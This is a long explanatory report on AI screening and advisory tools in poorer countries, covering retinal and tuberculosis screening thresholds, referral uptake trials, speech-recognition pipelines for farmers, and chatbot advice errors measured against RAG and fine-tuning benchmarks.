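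The larger obstacle is the shortage of readers. Screening 60% of 4.5 million people means 2.7 million patients a year, or 13,500 for each of 200 retina specialists. That is 54 every working day, on top of their surgery and clinics. Thailand could provide this safeguard for a study of 7,651 people, but a national programme would have to ration it. One option is to follow an evaluation in England, where human graders checked every image that the software flagged and a random 10% of those it cleared. That sample is too small to protect an individual patient whom the software misses, but it can show whether misses are becoming more common.

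### The same test at 10% and at 1% prevalence

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. The PPV of 79.2% in the Thai study implies that roughly one patient in six had vision-threatening retinopathy, and a clinic with healthier patients would get a lower figure from identical software, just as a farmer with a healthier field would from a crop classifier:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

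The table applies the Thai sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 patients.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 914 | 91 |
| Missed | 86 | 9 |
| Flagged without the disease | 414 | 455 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 95.4% |

At 10% prevalence, two out of three flagged patients need treatment or close follow-up for the disease. At 1% prevalence, five out of six flagged patients do not have it. Accuracy is slightly higher in the second clinic, even though a flag there is much less likely to be correct.

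The calculation uses the same sensitivity for both clinics, which probably overstates it for the second. Where few people are ill, cases are often milder and therefore harder to detect.

Google's model produced a real example of this effect in India. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked about 1% of the images from 45 sites that had already adopted it. For the most severe grades of retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%, both better than the Thai figures for vision-threatening disease. But because only 3.7% of patients with gradable images had disease that severe, the PPV was 50.7%, meaning that about half of the patients graded as severe did not have disease that severe. Nurses should know this before they tell a patient that the software found severe disease. The software graded the severe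 cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral.

### Choosing a threshold

Most screening software computes a score for each image and flags the patient if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms, so a developer can trade specificity for sensitivity without retraining the model.

If the score is a true probability, the best threshold depends on how much harm each error does:

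threshold = harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case)

If a missed case does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, a clinic should refer anyone with more than a 5% chance of disease. If the nearest hospital is a day's journey away, a false alarm does more harm and the threshold should go up.

A score that matches the probability of disease in one place will not match it where the disease is more or less common. Suppose a developer has tuned the software where 10% of patients have the disease, so that a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disease. In a clinic where 1% of patients have it, the same score means a chance of about 8%, because the image provides the same evidence but the patient was far less likely to be ill to begin with.

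Approved screening systems differ widely in how often they wrongly flag patients, so a clinic cannot choose one on regulatory approval alone. Researchers in England ran eight systems licensed for sale in Europe on 201,438 routine screening visits. According to the Retinal Physician review, the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of the visits at which the patient had no visible retinopathy. In England a human grader would clear those patients the same week or the next, but a clinic with no grader would send them all to hospital.

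Duggal and colleagues found an even wider spread in performance when they tested three commercial systems on the same 250 patients in India. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80% and specificity from 14% to 96%. One system flagged retinopathy in 89% of eyes, while the reference grader found it in 27%. The team had already dropped a fourth system, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, because its specificity was too low.

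The researchers chose the system with the fewest false alarms, although it missed nearly a third of the eyes with retinopathy. After the company improved it, they installed it at a health centre in Punjab. The paper reports a sensitivity of 99.6% for detecting retinopathy there, but its own counts contradict this. The software found the disease in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189, so the software missed at least a third of them. Its sensitivity was 79% for retinopathy serious enough to refer, and 26.5% for swelling at the centre of the retina, a common cause of sight loss in diabetes.

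### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Thresholds matter at least as much in screening for tuberculosis, where software scores a chest X-ray for signs of the disease. A high score does not confirm tuberculosis, so the next step is usually a laboratory test on sputum, the mucus a patient coughs up, and a poor programme can pay for only a limited number of these tests. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, and it expects programmes to set the threshold using data from their own patients.

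Software from the Thai company Perceptra reads chest X-rays in 611 Thai hospitals, with a target of 887 by the 2027 budget year, according to Bangkokbiznews' *เพอเซ็ปทรา เอไอ สัญชาติไทย* (2026), a promotional article in Thai. The hospital at the Sattahip naval base screens around 12,000 recruits a year and now gets results the same day instead of after one or two days. The article puts the software's accuracy there at 92%. That figure is of little help without sensitivity and specificity. Tuberculosis is rare among young recruits, so a program that called all of them healthy would probably be more than 99% accurate.

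One threshold will not suit every site. In a hypothetical example, a chest clinic and a barracks each screen 12,000 people, of whom 10% have tuberculosis at the clinic and 0.5% at the barracks. At a low threshold, the software finds 90% of people with tuberculosis and wrongly flags 20% of the others. At a high threshold, it finds 75% and wrongly flags 5%.

| | Cases found | Sputum tests | Tests per case found |
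|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, low threshold | 1,080 | 3,240 | 3 |
| Clinic, high threshold | 900 | 1,440 | 1.6 |
| Barracks, low threshold | 54 | 2,442 | 45 |
| Barracks, high threshold | 45 | 642 | 14 |

Lowering the threshold requires 1,800 extra tests at either site. Those tests find 180 more people with tuberculosis in the clinic and nine more in the barracks. A programme that can afford only one of the two should lower the threshold in the clinic. The argument for choosing the barracks is that recruits sleep close together, so one missed infection can spread to a dozen people.

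Past tuberculosis and HIV, as well as prevalence, are reasons to adjust the threshold. Healed tuberculosis leaves scars that can look like active disease, so a district with many former patients will have more false alarms at any given threshold. HIV can make tuberculosis look less typical on an X-ray, which lowers sensitivity. To learn how its own patients score and which cases it misses, a programme has to give sputum tests to some people below the threshold as well as those above it.

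Doctors at the 10-bed hospital on the island of Koh Tao used to read every X-ray. The hospital's director told Bangkokbiznews that they now look again only at 10 to 20 suspicious cases. If those come from the yearly check of 4,000 to 5,000 workers, a doctor sees at most one X-ray in 200. This is a great relief for a small hospital and may well be the right use of its doctors, but it lacks the safeguard in the Thai eye study, where a specialist over-read every image and could find patients whom the software had cleared by mistake. On Koh Tao, such a patient goes back to work, and the hospital learns of the error only if the illness gets worse.

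### From a correct referral to treatment

Screening saves sight only if the patient sees a specialist and gets treatment. In 2022, Yuan and Lee described some of the Thai system's expected benefits, including better attendance after an on-the-spot result, as "implied but unproven". Better evidence on attendance has since come from elsewhere.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania, described in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Software graded the retinal images of half the participants, who received face-to-face counselling straight away. For the others, a health worker at a nearby hospital graded the images, and they got their results and counselling by phone weeks later. Among those with diabetic retinopathy that required referral, 35.9% of the software group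 attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group. Those who attended went after an average of 10.9 days in the software group and 36.9 days in the other.

The trial compared two whole pathways, so its result is partly due to the conversation with a health worker. An earlier trial in Rwanda came closer to isolating the effect of faster results. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) describes how software graded everyone in that trial. Patients who needed referral were told either at once or three to five days later, after human grading. Attendance was 51.5% among those told at once and 39.6% among those told later. A human grader in the room could achieve the same effect, but few clinics have one.

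The evidence from Thailand is weaker. Leigh and colleagues include a 2025 study in which clinics alternated weekly between Google's system and manual grading. Attendance was 89.1% with the software. For manual grading, they give 70.9% in one part of the review and 77.3% in another, where they call the difference statistically insignificant. The software group also got text-message reminders, which could explain a gap of that size. The study reported 58.3% of images as ungradable, and the clinics began using pupil-widening drops only in its fourth month. Rejected photographs evidently remained a problem long after 2020.

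Attendance can also be far lower. In Punjab, Duggal and colleagues could confirm a review visit for only nine of 64 referred patients, and five of those nine had gone to places with no eye care. They reached fewer than half of the 64 by phone, so others may have gone. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* describes a centre that used AI alongside its usual screening. An optometrist there referred 79 people, and the researchers learned what had happened to 25 of them. Seven of the 25 had retinopathy, and three of those seven had received injections or laser treatment.

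Google has meanwhile handed expansion to other companies. In October 2024 it licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, which planned to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years but still needed local approvals (Google, *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*). The Thai partner is Perceptra, the chest X-ray company. Wang (2025), in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*, puts Thailand's share at about 1 million, or about 100,000 a year in a country where 6 million people have diabetes.

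In November 2026 the health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that includes developing AI retinal screening and raising the number of people screened from 2 million to 4 million, according to Sanook's *สธ.-ไบเออร์ ดัน AI คัดกรองโรคจอประสาทตา* (2026). Bayer sells an injection for diabetic eye disease, so it stands to profit from more diagnoses, though many of the patients would benefit too. If clinics referred people at the rate of the prospective study, 4 million screenings would produce about 1.26 million referrals, or 840 for each of the 1,500 ophthalmologists Thailand had in 2019.

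## Spoken questions, translation and local languages

Farmers can photograph a diseased leaf, but they have to use words to ask when to plant. Those who read little or own only a basic phone have to ask aloud, and the software that answers them usually does most of its processing in English. The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), which the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran, built five advisory services for such farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. One is FarmerChat, and another uses the phone lines of Viamo, a Canadian company that serves people without internet access.

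### One question, five steps

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who phones a service when the rains are late and asks in Swahili when to plant.

1. A speech recognition model turns her recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation model turns the text into English.
3. The service identifies the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast. It fetches the forecast and searches a collection of farming documents for planting advice, and an LLM writes an answer from both. Writing from retrieved passages in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
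4. The translation model turns the answer into Swahili.
5. A speech synthesis model reads it aloud, five to eight seconds after she asked.

Each step uses only the output of the previous one. The LLM in step 3 receives an English sentence but not the recording, so it cannot check the sentence against what she said.

Collis and colleagues report two errors of this kind in Hindi. Some farmers pronounce "mushroom" as *mushraum*. The speech recognition software transcribed this as the similar-sounding *machchharon*, which the translation model translated as "mosquitoes". The other error may have occurred without any mistake in speech recognition. The word for paddy, or unmilled rice, can be spelled *dhaan* or *dhan*, and two of the best translation systems, one of them Google's, mistook some spellings for the word for money.

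RAG does not protect against these errors. A search for mosquitoes finds passages about mosquitoes, and the LLM can summarise them accurately, so checking the answer against its sources would not reveal the error.

### How errors add up

If each of the five steps handles 95% of questions correctly, about 77% of questions (0.95⁵) get through all five without an error, and nearly a quarter of callers get a bad answer. This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier mistake.

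Later steps repair some recognition mistakes. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tested ten recognition systems on 10,934 voice recordings from FarmerChat. One of the most frequent Hindi errors was *makai* for *makka*, but both words mean maize, so an LLM would probably still answer correctly. Repetition also helps. The Embu farmer says "beans" twice, so the service can miss one and still identify the crop.

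Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A caller with a strong local accent on a bad line is more likely to get a garbled transcript, which is then harder to translate. If all the errors fell on the same 5% of callers, 95% of questions would get through without an error instead of 77%, but that 5% would get a bad answer every time they called.

One weak step can matter more than the number of steps. If recognition works for 60% of questions and each of the other four steps works for 95%, 49% of questions get through all five. Perfecting the other four would raise that only to 60%.

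### Recognition quality in local languages

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaces, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words, and OpenAI's Whisper reached 125.6% on Odia, a language of eastern India.

In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper on Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and Kikuyu (also called Gikuyu), which about 8 million Kenyans speak. In *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, Gatere (2026) adapted an Nvidia model to transcribe three Kenyan languages while the speaker is still talking.

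| Language | Recordings | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Bihar) | Questions to FarmerChat | 16.2% (best system) | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
| Telugu | Questions to FarmerChat | 33.2% (best system) | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
| Odia | Questions to FarmerChat | 35.1% (best system) | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
| Kinyarwanda | Single speakers, little noise | 7.1% | Akera and colleagues |
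| Kikuyu | Curated recordings | 30.3% | Akera and colleagues |
| Kikuyu | Project test set, live transcription | 43.0% | Gatere |
| Dholuo | Project test set, live transcription | 34.0% | Gatere |
| Kalenjin | Project test set, unfinished model | 68.7% | Gatere |

The test sets differ too much for a strict ranking, but the gaps between the error rates are large. In a 17-word question like the Embu farmer's, the software would get about three words wrong at the Bihar rate and about seven at the live Kikuyu rate.

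Some of these errors are harmless. Gatere's Kikuyu model got 43% of words wrong but only 7.8% of characters when spaces were ignored. Many of its mistakes must be single letters or misplaced spaces, and a Kikuyu speaker could understand the text despite most of them. Faulty reference transcripts also inflate the error rate. Akera and colleagues found signs of such faults in 38.6% of the Kikuyu recordings with the highest error rates.

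Spelling differences in a transcript may affect a translation model more than a human reader. Three AIEP partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 Kikuyu farmers and used the validated part to train the best Kikuyu speech recogniser then available. When they added translation, the results were much poorer. Collis and colleagues suspect the cause is the marks Kikuyu uses over the letters i and u, which recognition models write in different ways. The translation changes substantially depending on which symbol is used.

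In other cases the word error rate understates how bad a transcript is. Chandrashekar and colleagues found *gehun* (wheat) transcribed as *gaon* (village), which is only one wrong word but removes the crop from the question. The systems also wrote *dabav* (pressure) for *dava*, the everyday word for medicine or pesticide, 200 times. The researchers therefore devised a measure that gives crop and pest names four times the weight of ordinary words. An operator choosing by plain error rate in Hindi would have picked Google's speech service, which had the lowest. But its weighted error rate was 24.5%, against 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model.

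Farmers often ask questions with other people nearby, so other voices also end up in the transcript. Gemini's Hindi error rate was 53.5% when the researchers counted everything it transcribed and 18.5% when they counted only the main speaker's words.

### Delays and the people left out

All five AIEP services struggled to answer spoken questions consistently within five seconds. One team used models hosted in the same country and sent smaller audio files, which cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under ten seconds. The earlier delay must have been about four minutes. Ten seconds is tolerable in an app that shows a progress symbol, but on a phone line the caller hears silence and may hang up.

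The services worked reasonably well in English, Hindi and Swahili. Kikuyu and Bhojpuri, a language of Bihar, remained difficult, and the services often performed too poorly in such languages to be offered. Embu has its own language, Kiembu, so even the farmer in the example may be asking in her second language.

Collis and colleagues found phone lines essential for reaching women and older people, who often lack a smartphone or are not used to apps. But people who cannot read have probably had little schooling, and many Kenyans and Biharis learn Swahili or standard Hindi at school. The people who most need a voice service are therefore often the ones whose speech the software transcribes worst. Satisfaction surveys can miss these people. In the initiative's own survey of 800 farmers, 30% had a university degree or other higher qualification.

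Adding a language is expensive but feasible. Akera and colleagues cut the error rate for Kinyarwanda speech recognition from 44% to 12.5% with 50 hours of training speech, and to 9.8% with 200 hours. Microsoft likewise reports that gains level off after about 150 to 300 hours of labelled speech. The recordings should come from the setting where people will use the software, because in the same tests, making a fifth of the training data match that setting cut character errors by up to 83% in recognisers built on LLMs. Microsoft Research's *Paza* describes how farmers tried early Kikuyu and Swahili models on phones and pointed out the most disruptive errors. But Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard*, which compares recognition systems, covers 61 of them.

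### What reading the question back would add

Unlike someone who types a question, a caller cannot see the words the software is answering and hears only the answer, in a clear synthetic voice. A mushroom grower who gets an answer about mosquitoes will notice the mistake and can ask again, losing a few minutes. Errors are more dangerous when the answer still seems to fit the question. If the software confused the Swahili words *maharagwe* (beans) and *mahindi* (maize) on a noisy line, the Embu farmer asking about beans could get a planting date for maize. The date would sound reasonable for beans, and she would have no reason to doubt it unless the answer named the crop.

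To guard against this, a service should take the English sentence it is about to search with, restate it in the caller's language in different words, and ask her to confirm it. For example, it could ask whether she wants to get rid of mosquitoes. This would expose errors in both recognition and translation. Reading out the transcript would catch few of the errors described above, because *machchharon* sounds much like *mushraum*, and *dhan* much like *dhaan*, so the farmer would probably confirm a wrong transcript.

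In the example with five steps at 95%, the first two steps spoil 9.75% of questions. If callers caught four-fifths of those errors when the service read their question back, and their second attempt succeeded, 84% of all questions would get through instead of 77%. Reading the question back cannot fix a poor search or a mistranslated answer, and it makes every caller wait longer, including the 90% whose question was right the first time. The wait is easier to justify for a question about a pesticide dose than for one about market prices, so a service could ask for confirmation only when a mistake would have serious consequences. At the very least, it could begin each answer by naming the crop and the problem, which takes about two seconds and lets the caller disregard an answer to the wrong question.

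### A voice line for health workers in Nigeria

Viamo has put a general voice assistant on basic phones. The assistant converts the caller's speech to text, generates an answer using curated local content and reads it out, according to Okeke (2025) in *Viamo launches offline AI assistant for basic phones*. Viamo and the global health non-profit PATH are testing a toll-free medical line, the Community Health Extension Worker Assistant (CHEWA), with health workers in Nigeria who diagnose patients and decide on treatment after limited medical training.

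The case for the line is based partly on an earlier study in southern Nigeria, in which such workers got good results when they could phone a doctor. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) presents the software as a way to offer similar support without needing a doctor for each call. A fair test would therefore compare workers using the software with both workers who have no help and workers who can phone a doctor.

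PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a plan for 100 health workers in the states of Kano and Oyo to use the line in about 3,000 patient encounters, or 30 each. A panel of medical experts would review transcripts on the same day. If an answer was unsafe, an expert would phone the worker with the correct information, and the worker would follow a set procedure to reach the patient. PATH published both documents in the summer of 2025, around the time recruitment began, so they describe the trial's design but report no results.

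The expert review should catch many wrong answers to correctly transcribed questions, but a misheard question could get past it. Suppose a worker asks for the dose for a 15 kg child and the software writes 50 kg. If the answer is right for 50 kg, an expert who reads only the transcript will approve it. The worker has the child in front of her and may notice that the dose is too large. The experts would have to listen to the recordings to catch the error themselves, at least for questions that contain a weight, an age or a drug name.

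The language of a question may matter less once its text is correct. CHW Central (2026) reports that in a Rwandan test of health workers' questions, answer quality was only slightly lower in the local language.

### Models that take speech directly

Some newer models accept a recording and produce an answer or a translation without a separate transcription step. In Nigerian languages, the best of them make far fewer errors than a pipeline that transcribes first. Maltais, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaS2ST*, asked bilingual speakers to rate spoken translations from 0 to 100. The systems included Gemini 3.1, which took the speech directly, and a pipeline of open models for recognition and translation. Both then used the same kind of separate speech synthesis to produce the audio.

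| Translation into English | Gemini 3.1 | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 99.2 | 75.0 |
| Yoruba | 93.2 | 74.7 |
| Igbo | 72.8 | 47.5 |

The two systems also made different kinds of mistakes when translating from English, the step that puts advice into the user's language. The pipeline was prone to errors in numbers and symbols, while Gemini got most numbers right but made more mistakes with words such as verbs and adverbs. Getting numbers right is an advantage when the advice includes a pesticide dose, although a wrong verb can also make the advice wrong.

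Gemini is probably a stronger model than those in the pipeline, which could explain part of its lead. *VoxSumm* (2026) made a closer comparison, using summaries and translations of spoken news. Even when Gemini handled the text stages of a pipeline, after a separate speech recogniser, the results were worse than when it received the audio directly.

Other models that take speech directly do much worse. In automatic scoring by Maltais and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-Audio did worse than the pipeline when translating Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba into English. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on spoken questions about pictures in 15 African languages, including Kikuyu. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with speech as with text, while models with freely available weights got almost no open-ended questions right. *Afrispeech Semantics* (2026) used recordings of African-accented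 speech and found that pipelines with a strong recogniser and a strong LLM beat direct models at judging whether a statement followed from what the speaker had said. A charity that wants to run an open model on its own servers, for privacy or to cut delays, may therefore still be better off with a pipeline.

These results come from cleaner speech than an advisory line receives. The Nigerian volunteers read out sentences from the news, and the researchers re-recorded noisy test recordings. A farmer calling in hesitates, mixes languages and uses local names for pests, and the phone line removes the high frequencies that help distinguish an "s" from an "f".

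Leading models also still perform poorly in small languages. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash had a word error rate of 14.5% in Hindi but 50.0% in Maithili, which millions of people in Bihar speak. The paper's own specialised Indian model had a rate of 27.5% in Maithili. For a Maithili speaker, a recogniser trained on her language may therefore be a better first step than a leading general-purpose model.

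A pipeline also produces a transcript and a translation, so the operator can see where "mushroom" became "mosquitoes". The operator of a direct model can request a transcript too, but it may not match what the model based its answer on. Someone who speaks the farmer's language would have to listen to the recording to find out whether the model misunderstood her.

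## Wrong content in chatbot advice

A chatbot can transcribe and translate a question correctly and still give a wrong answer. Users are less likely to notice this error than a misheard question, because the wrong dose of a familiar product sounds as plausible as the right one.

### Four kinds of error

The best-known error is an invented fact. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) gives an example from Bangladesh in which a farmer asks what to spray on rice with blast, a fungal disease. The official advice is 2 g of mancozeb per litre of water, but the model recommends 5 g of carbendazim. Carbendazim is a real fungicide, so the farmer has no warning that the recommendation has no source.

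Advice can also be wrong for the user's area but correct elsewhere. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* that rice farmers in Bihar and western Kenya need different advice because their pests and pesticide rules differ. Planting dates vary even more. In *Can AI Teach Farmers?*, a post for the Borlaug Institute for South Asia, Durgude compared crop calendars from four chatbots with standard local practice, which was to sow on 30 March. ChatGPT recommended 1 March, DeepSeek 15 March, Gemini 1 April and a fourth chatbot 15 April. Each date may well suit some district. Durgude ranks DeepSeek's date as the closest, although Gemini's was only two days off.

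Chatbot answers can leave out a necessary step. Durgude found that the chatbots often failed to tell farmers to split their fertiliser into several applications, so a farmer who followed them could apply it all at once and lose much of it to the rain. In health, a worker who asks how to bring down a child's fever might get the correct dose of paracetamol but no advice to test for malaria. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) measured such omissions using 100 real cases in which doctors had written to specialists at a teaching hospital for advice. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that, across 20 LLMs and four clinical tools, up to 24.6% of cases drew recommendations that could cause severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The cases come from a well-equipped hospital, so the rates may differ in a village clinic.

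The fourth error is answering a question that lacks a necessary detail. A farmer who writes "the leaves are turning yellow, what should I do?" has not named the crop, and no single answer is right for both rice and chillies. In *KrishokTech*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) collected 200 real treatment questions from Bangladeshi farmers and found that 30 of them named no crop. Their software asks for the crop before it looks for advice.

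Each error needs a different remedy. An operator can catch an invented dose by comparing the answer with its source. This comparison will not catch advice taken accurately from another region's manual, or a missing step if the operator checks only what the answer contains. When the question is incomplete, the software has to ask for more information.

### An early test of ChatGPT

Researchers found most of these errors soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Large language models and agricultural extension services* (2023), Tzachor, Devare and colleagues tested ChatGPT as an adviser to Nigerian cassava farmers. According to a university press release, *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), the test covered versions 3.5 and 4 and found ambiguous advice on pesticides for fall armyworm and wrong timing for a cassava herbicide.

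Koo, Devare and King, who helped write the study, give a milder account in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* They write that the answers on weed control ignored the crop's growth stage or recommended products that smallholders could not afford, but were "not technically inaccurate". The study itself does report inaccuracies in planting time, seed rate and fertiliser use, in a passage that Ambrook, a farm software company, quotes on its blog. The dispute over the herbicide may be partly about whether an answer that names a herbicide without the growth stage is wrong or only incomplete. A farmer who follows such an answer may spray at a time that damages the cassava.

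Both models are long out of date, so the test provides little evidence of how often current assistants make mistakes. Its results led the researchers to call for human experts and better local data in the design of such tools.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Purpose-built services now try to limit errors with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model writes its answer from retrieved passages. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes how an early version of FarmerChat used RAG.

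1. Digital Green collects vetted material, such as training manuals, lists of banned chemicals and transcripts of farming videos. Software cuts it into short passages and converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a question arrives, an LLM rewrites it so that it makes sense alone. "And the second spray?" might become "When should I spray potatoes against late blight for the second time?" The LLM also breaks a complicated question into simpler ones.
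3. The software converts the question into an embedding too, and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Another LLM call discards irrelevant passages and ranks the rest.
4. An LLM receives the question with the best passages and writes the answer.

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

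It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes a chatbot less likely to invent facts because the model can copy a dose from a retrieved passage instead of reconstructing it from training. Using local manuals as the source reduces advice that is wrong for the farmer's region. When a government bans a pesticide, the operator can replace the document without retraining the model. But the search can miss the passage the farmer needs.

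Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, tested retrieval with 900 questions in Bengali and 2,882 passages from 284 official Bangladeshi publications. Embedding search put the right passage in its top ten results for 97% of formally worded safety questions, but for only 9.3% of farmers' questions. Farmers describe what they see, such as yellow leaves, while the manuals use the name of the virus. The test counted only one passage per question as correct, so the search may sometimes have found another useful one. The same rule applied to the formal questions, however, so it is unlikely to explain the 88-point gap.

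Adding keyword search to embeddings raised the share of all questions for which the system found the right passage from 46.4% to 53.9%. But translating the questions into English while leaving the documents in Bengali cut keyword search's success rate from 50.6% to 0.4%.

A search can also retrieve advice for the wrong crop. In *KrishokTech*, an ordinary search returned at least one passage about a different crop in its top five results for 36.5% of 400 deliberately difficult questions. Even a perfect search would reproduce flaws in the manuals, such as Kenya's recommended fertiliser rates, which maximise the harvest at the expense of the farmer's profit.

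### KrishokChat: errors that remain with the right passage

Researchers can separate poor searching from poor use of the search results by giving the model the correct passage. The KrishokChat benchmark, published in June 2026, does this for Bengali farming advice. Its 85,979 test items come from official publications and cover general knowledge, treatments, tables, and questions that a model should decline or ask about. Each reference answer on treatments is copied from a cited source, so the researchers can check every chemical and dose against the original. They also collected 1,000 real questions from interviews with farmers, public Facebook groups and a farming website.

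The researchers tested five models as released and fine-tuned a sixth, KrishokChat-4B, by training an existing small model further on their own material. An answer counted as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched the source. It counted as a hallucination if it contained a chemical or dose that the source did not support.

| Model | Correct, no passage | Hallucination, no passage | Correct, with passage | Hallucination, with passage |
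|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 43.64% | 15.90% | 51.73% | 4.91% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 38.73% | 9.83% | 54.05% | 4.05% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.92% | 9.47% | 49.79% | 7.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.43% | 1.73% | 30.64% | 5.49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.29% | 2.02% | 41.33% | 4.62% |
| KrishokChat-4B | 35.55% | 8.96% | 34.97% | 6.07% |

Even when given the right passage, the models hallucinated a chemical or dose in 4.05–7.00% of answers. The passage reduced hallucinations in four models but increased them in Llama and Qwen. Those two had mostly named no treatment without the passage, and they named one more often when they had it.

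Neither Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite nor GPT-OSS-120B was a frontier model by June 2026, though Reza and colleagues describe them as such. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from 2025. The other four are smaller open models. The results therefore don't show how often the strongest assistants make such errors. They are more relevant to a charity that wants a cheap model or one it can run on its own servers.

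Most of the other answers counted as omissions, which made up about 42% of answers for Gemma, the most accurate model when given the passage. The scoring is strict. An answer that gives the active ingredient instead of the product name does not count as correct, so a farmer could have used some of the answers that failed.

KrishokChat-4B, a fine-tuned model, did poorly on questions in farmers' own words. Its answers were scored from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. With no passage to draw on, the model scored 0.31 on the benchmark's general questions and 0.12 on 350 real questions from farmers. The share of answers with unsupported numbers was 20% on the general questions and 41% on the real ones. Training on questions that a program had generated from manuals evidently did not prepare the model for short, colloquial ones.

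Gemini's score rose from 0.10 to 0.22 with the same change of questions, so real wording does not lower every model's score. About 38% of its answers to farmers still contained unsupported numbers. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a correct answer in different words scores badly. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 0.0002 is so low that something probably went wrong with the run.

### Fine-tuning that teaches a model always to answer

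The benchmark includes 323 questions that a model should not answer straight away. It should decline 51 of them and ask for a missing detail in the other 272. The models that had not been fine-tuned did this in only 2.8% to 23.8% of cases, and KrishokChat-4B did it once (0.31%).

A likely cause is that every example in the model's training data came with an answer, so the training rewarded answering and never asking questions. Reza and colleagues did not test this by adding refusals to the data. They also reported results only for other models, not for the original small model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the training reduced the model's tendency to ask or decline to answer.

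Some of the prescribed refusals are also debatable. If a farmer says his rice has a pest and asks which pesticide to use, the chatbot should, according to the benchmark, tell him to take a photograph or description to the nearest extension officer. That is sound advice where an officer is available, but otherwise he will probably ask the pesticide dealer, and a better response would be to ask him what the insect looks like.

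Digital Green has tried fine-tuning on a different kind of material, facts drawn from answers to 11,966 questions from FarmerChat users. Four agricultural experts reviewed the answers and corrected them for conditions in Bihar. Software then split them into 110,723 single facts, such as the amount of urea to apply 21 days after transplanting rice. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues trained GPT-4o Mini to respond to a question with a list of such facts, which a second model turned into a friendly reply with safety precautions.

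After fine-tuning, the share of the experts' facts that the model included (recall) rose from 26.2% to 50.3% on questions held back from training, but the share of the model's own facts that matched the experts' (precision) fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. Some of the unmatched facts may have been true, because anything missing from the experts' list counted against the model. Experts who compared 308 pairs of answers without knowing which was which preferred the fine-tuned model in 65.9% of them.

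The paper defends this trade-off by arguing that omitting a dose or a precaution is riskier than adding something slightly imprecise. That is reasonable for precautions, but an added fact can also be a wrong dose, as in the paper's example of 5 ml of an insecticide per litre of water instead of 0.5 ml. On 200 pesticide questions, 1.4% of the model's answers contradicted the experts, compared with 3.2% for untuned models. This is mildly reassuring, but it amounts to about three contradictions against six, too few for a firm conclusion.

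The quality of the training data mattered more than the quantity. When the team added machine-generated examples, increasing the set from about 12,000 to 62,000, recall dropped to 23.6%, below that of the untuned model. It recovered to 43.8% with 130,000 examples.

The study did not compare fine-tuning with RAG, which FarmerChat already used, although operators would most like to know which works better. The models were also old by 2026. Gemini 1.5 Pro included 42.1% of the experts' facts without fine-tuning, so a current model might gain much less from it.

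### Rwandan health workers' questions

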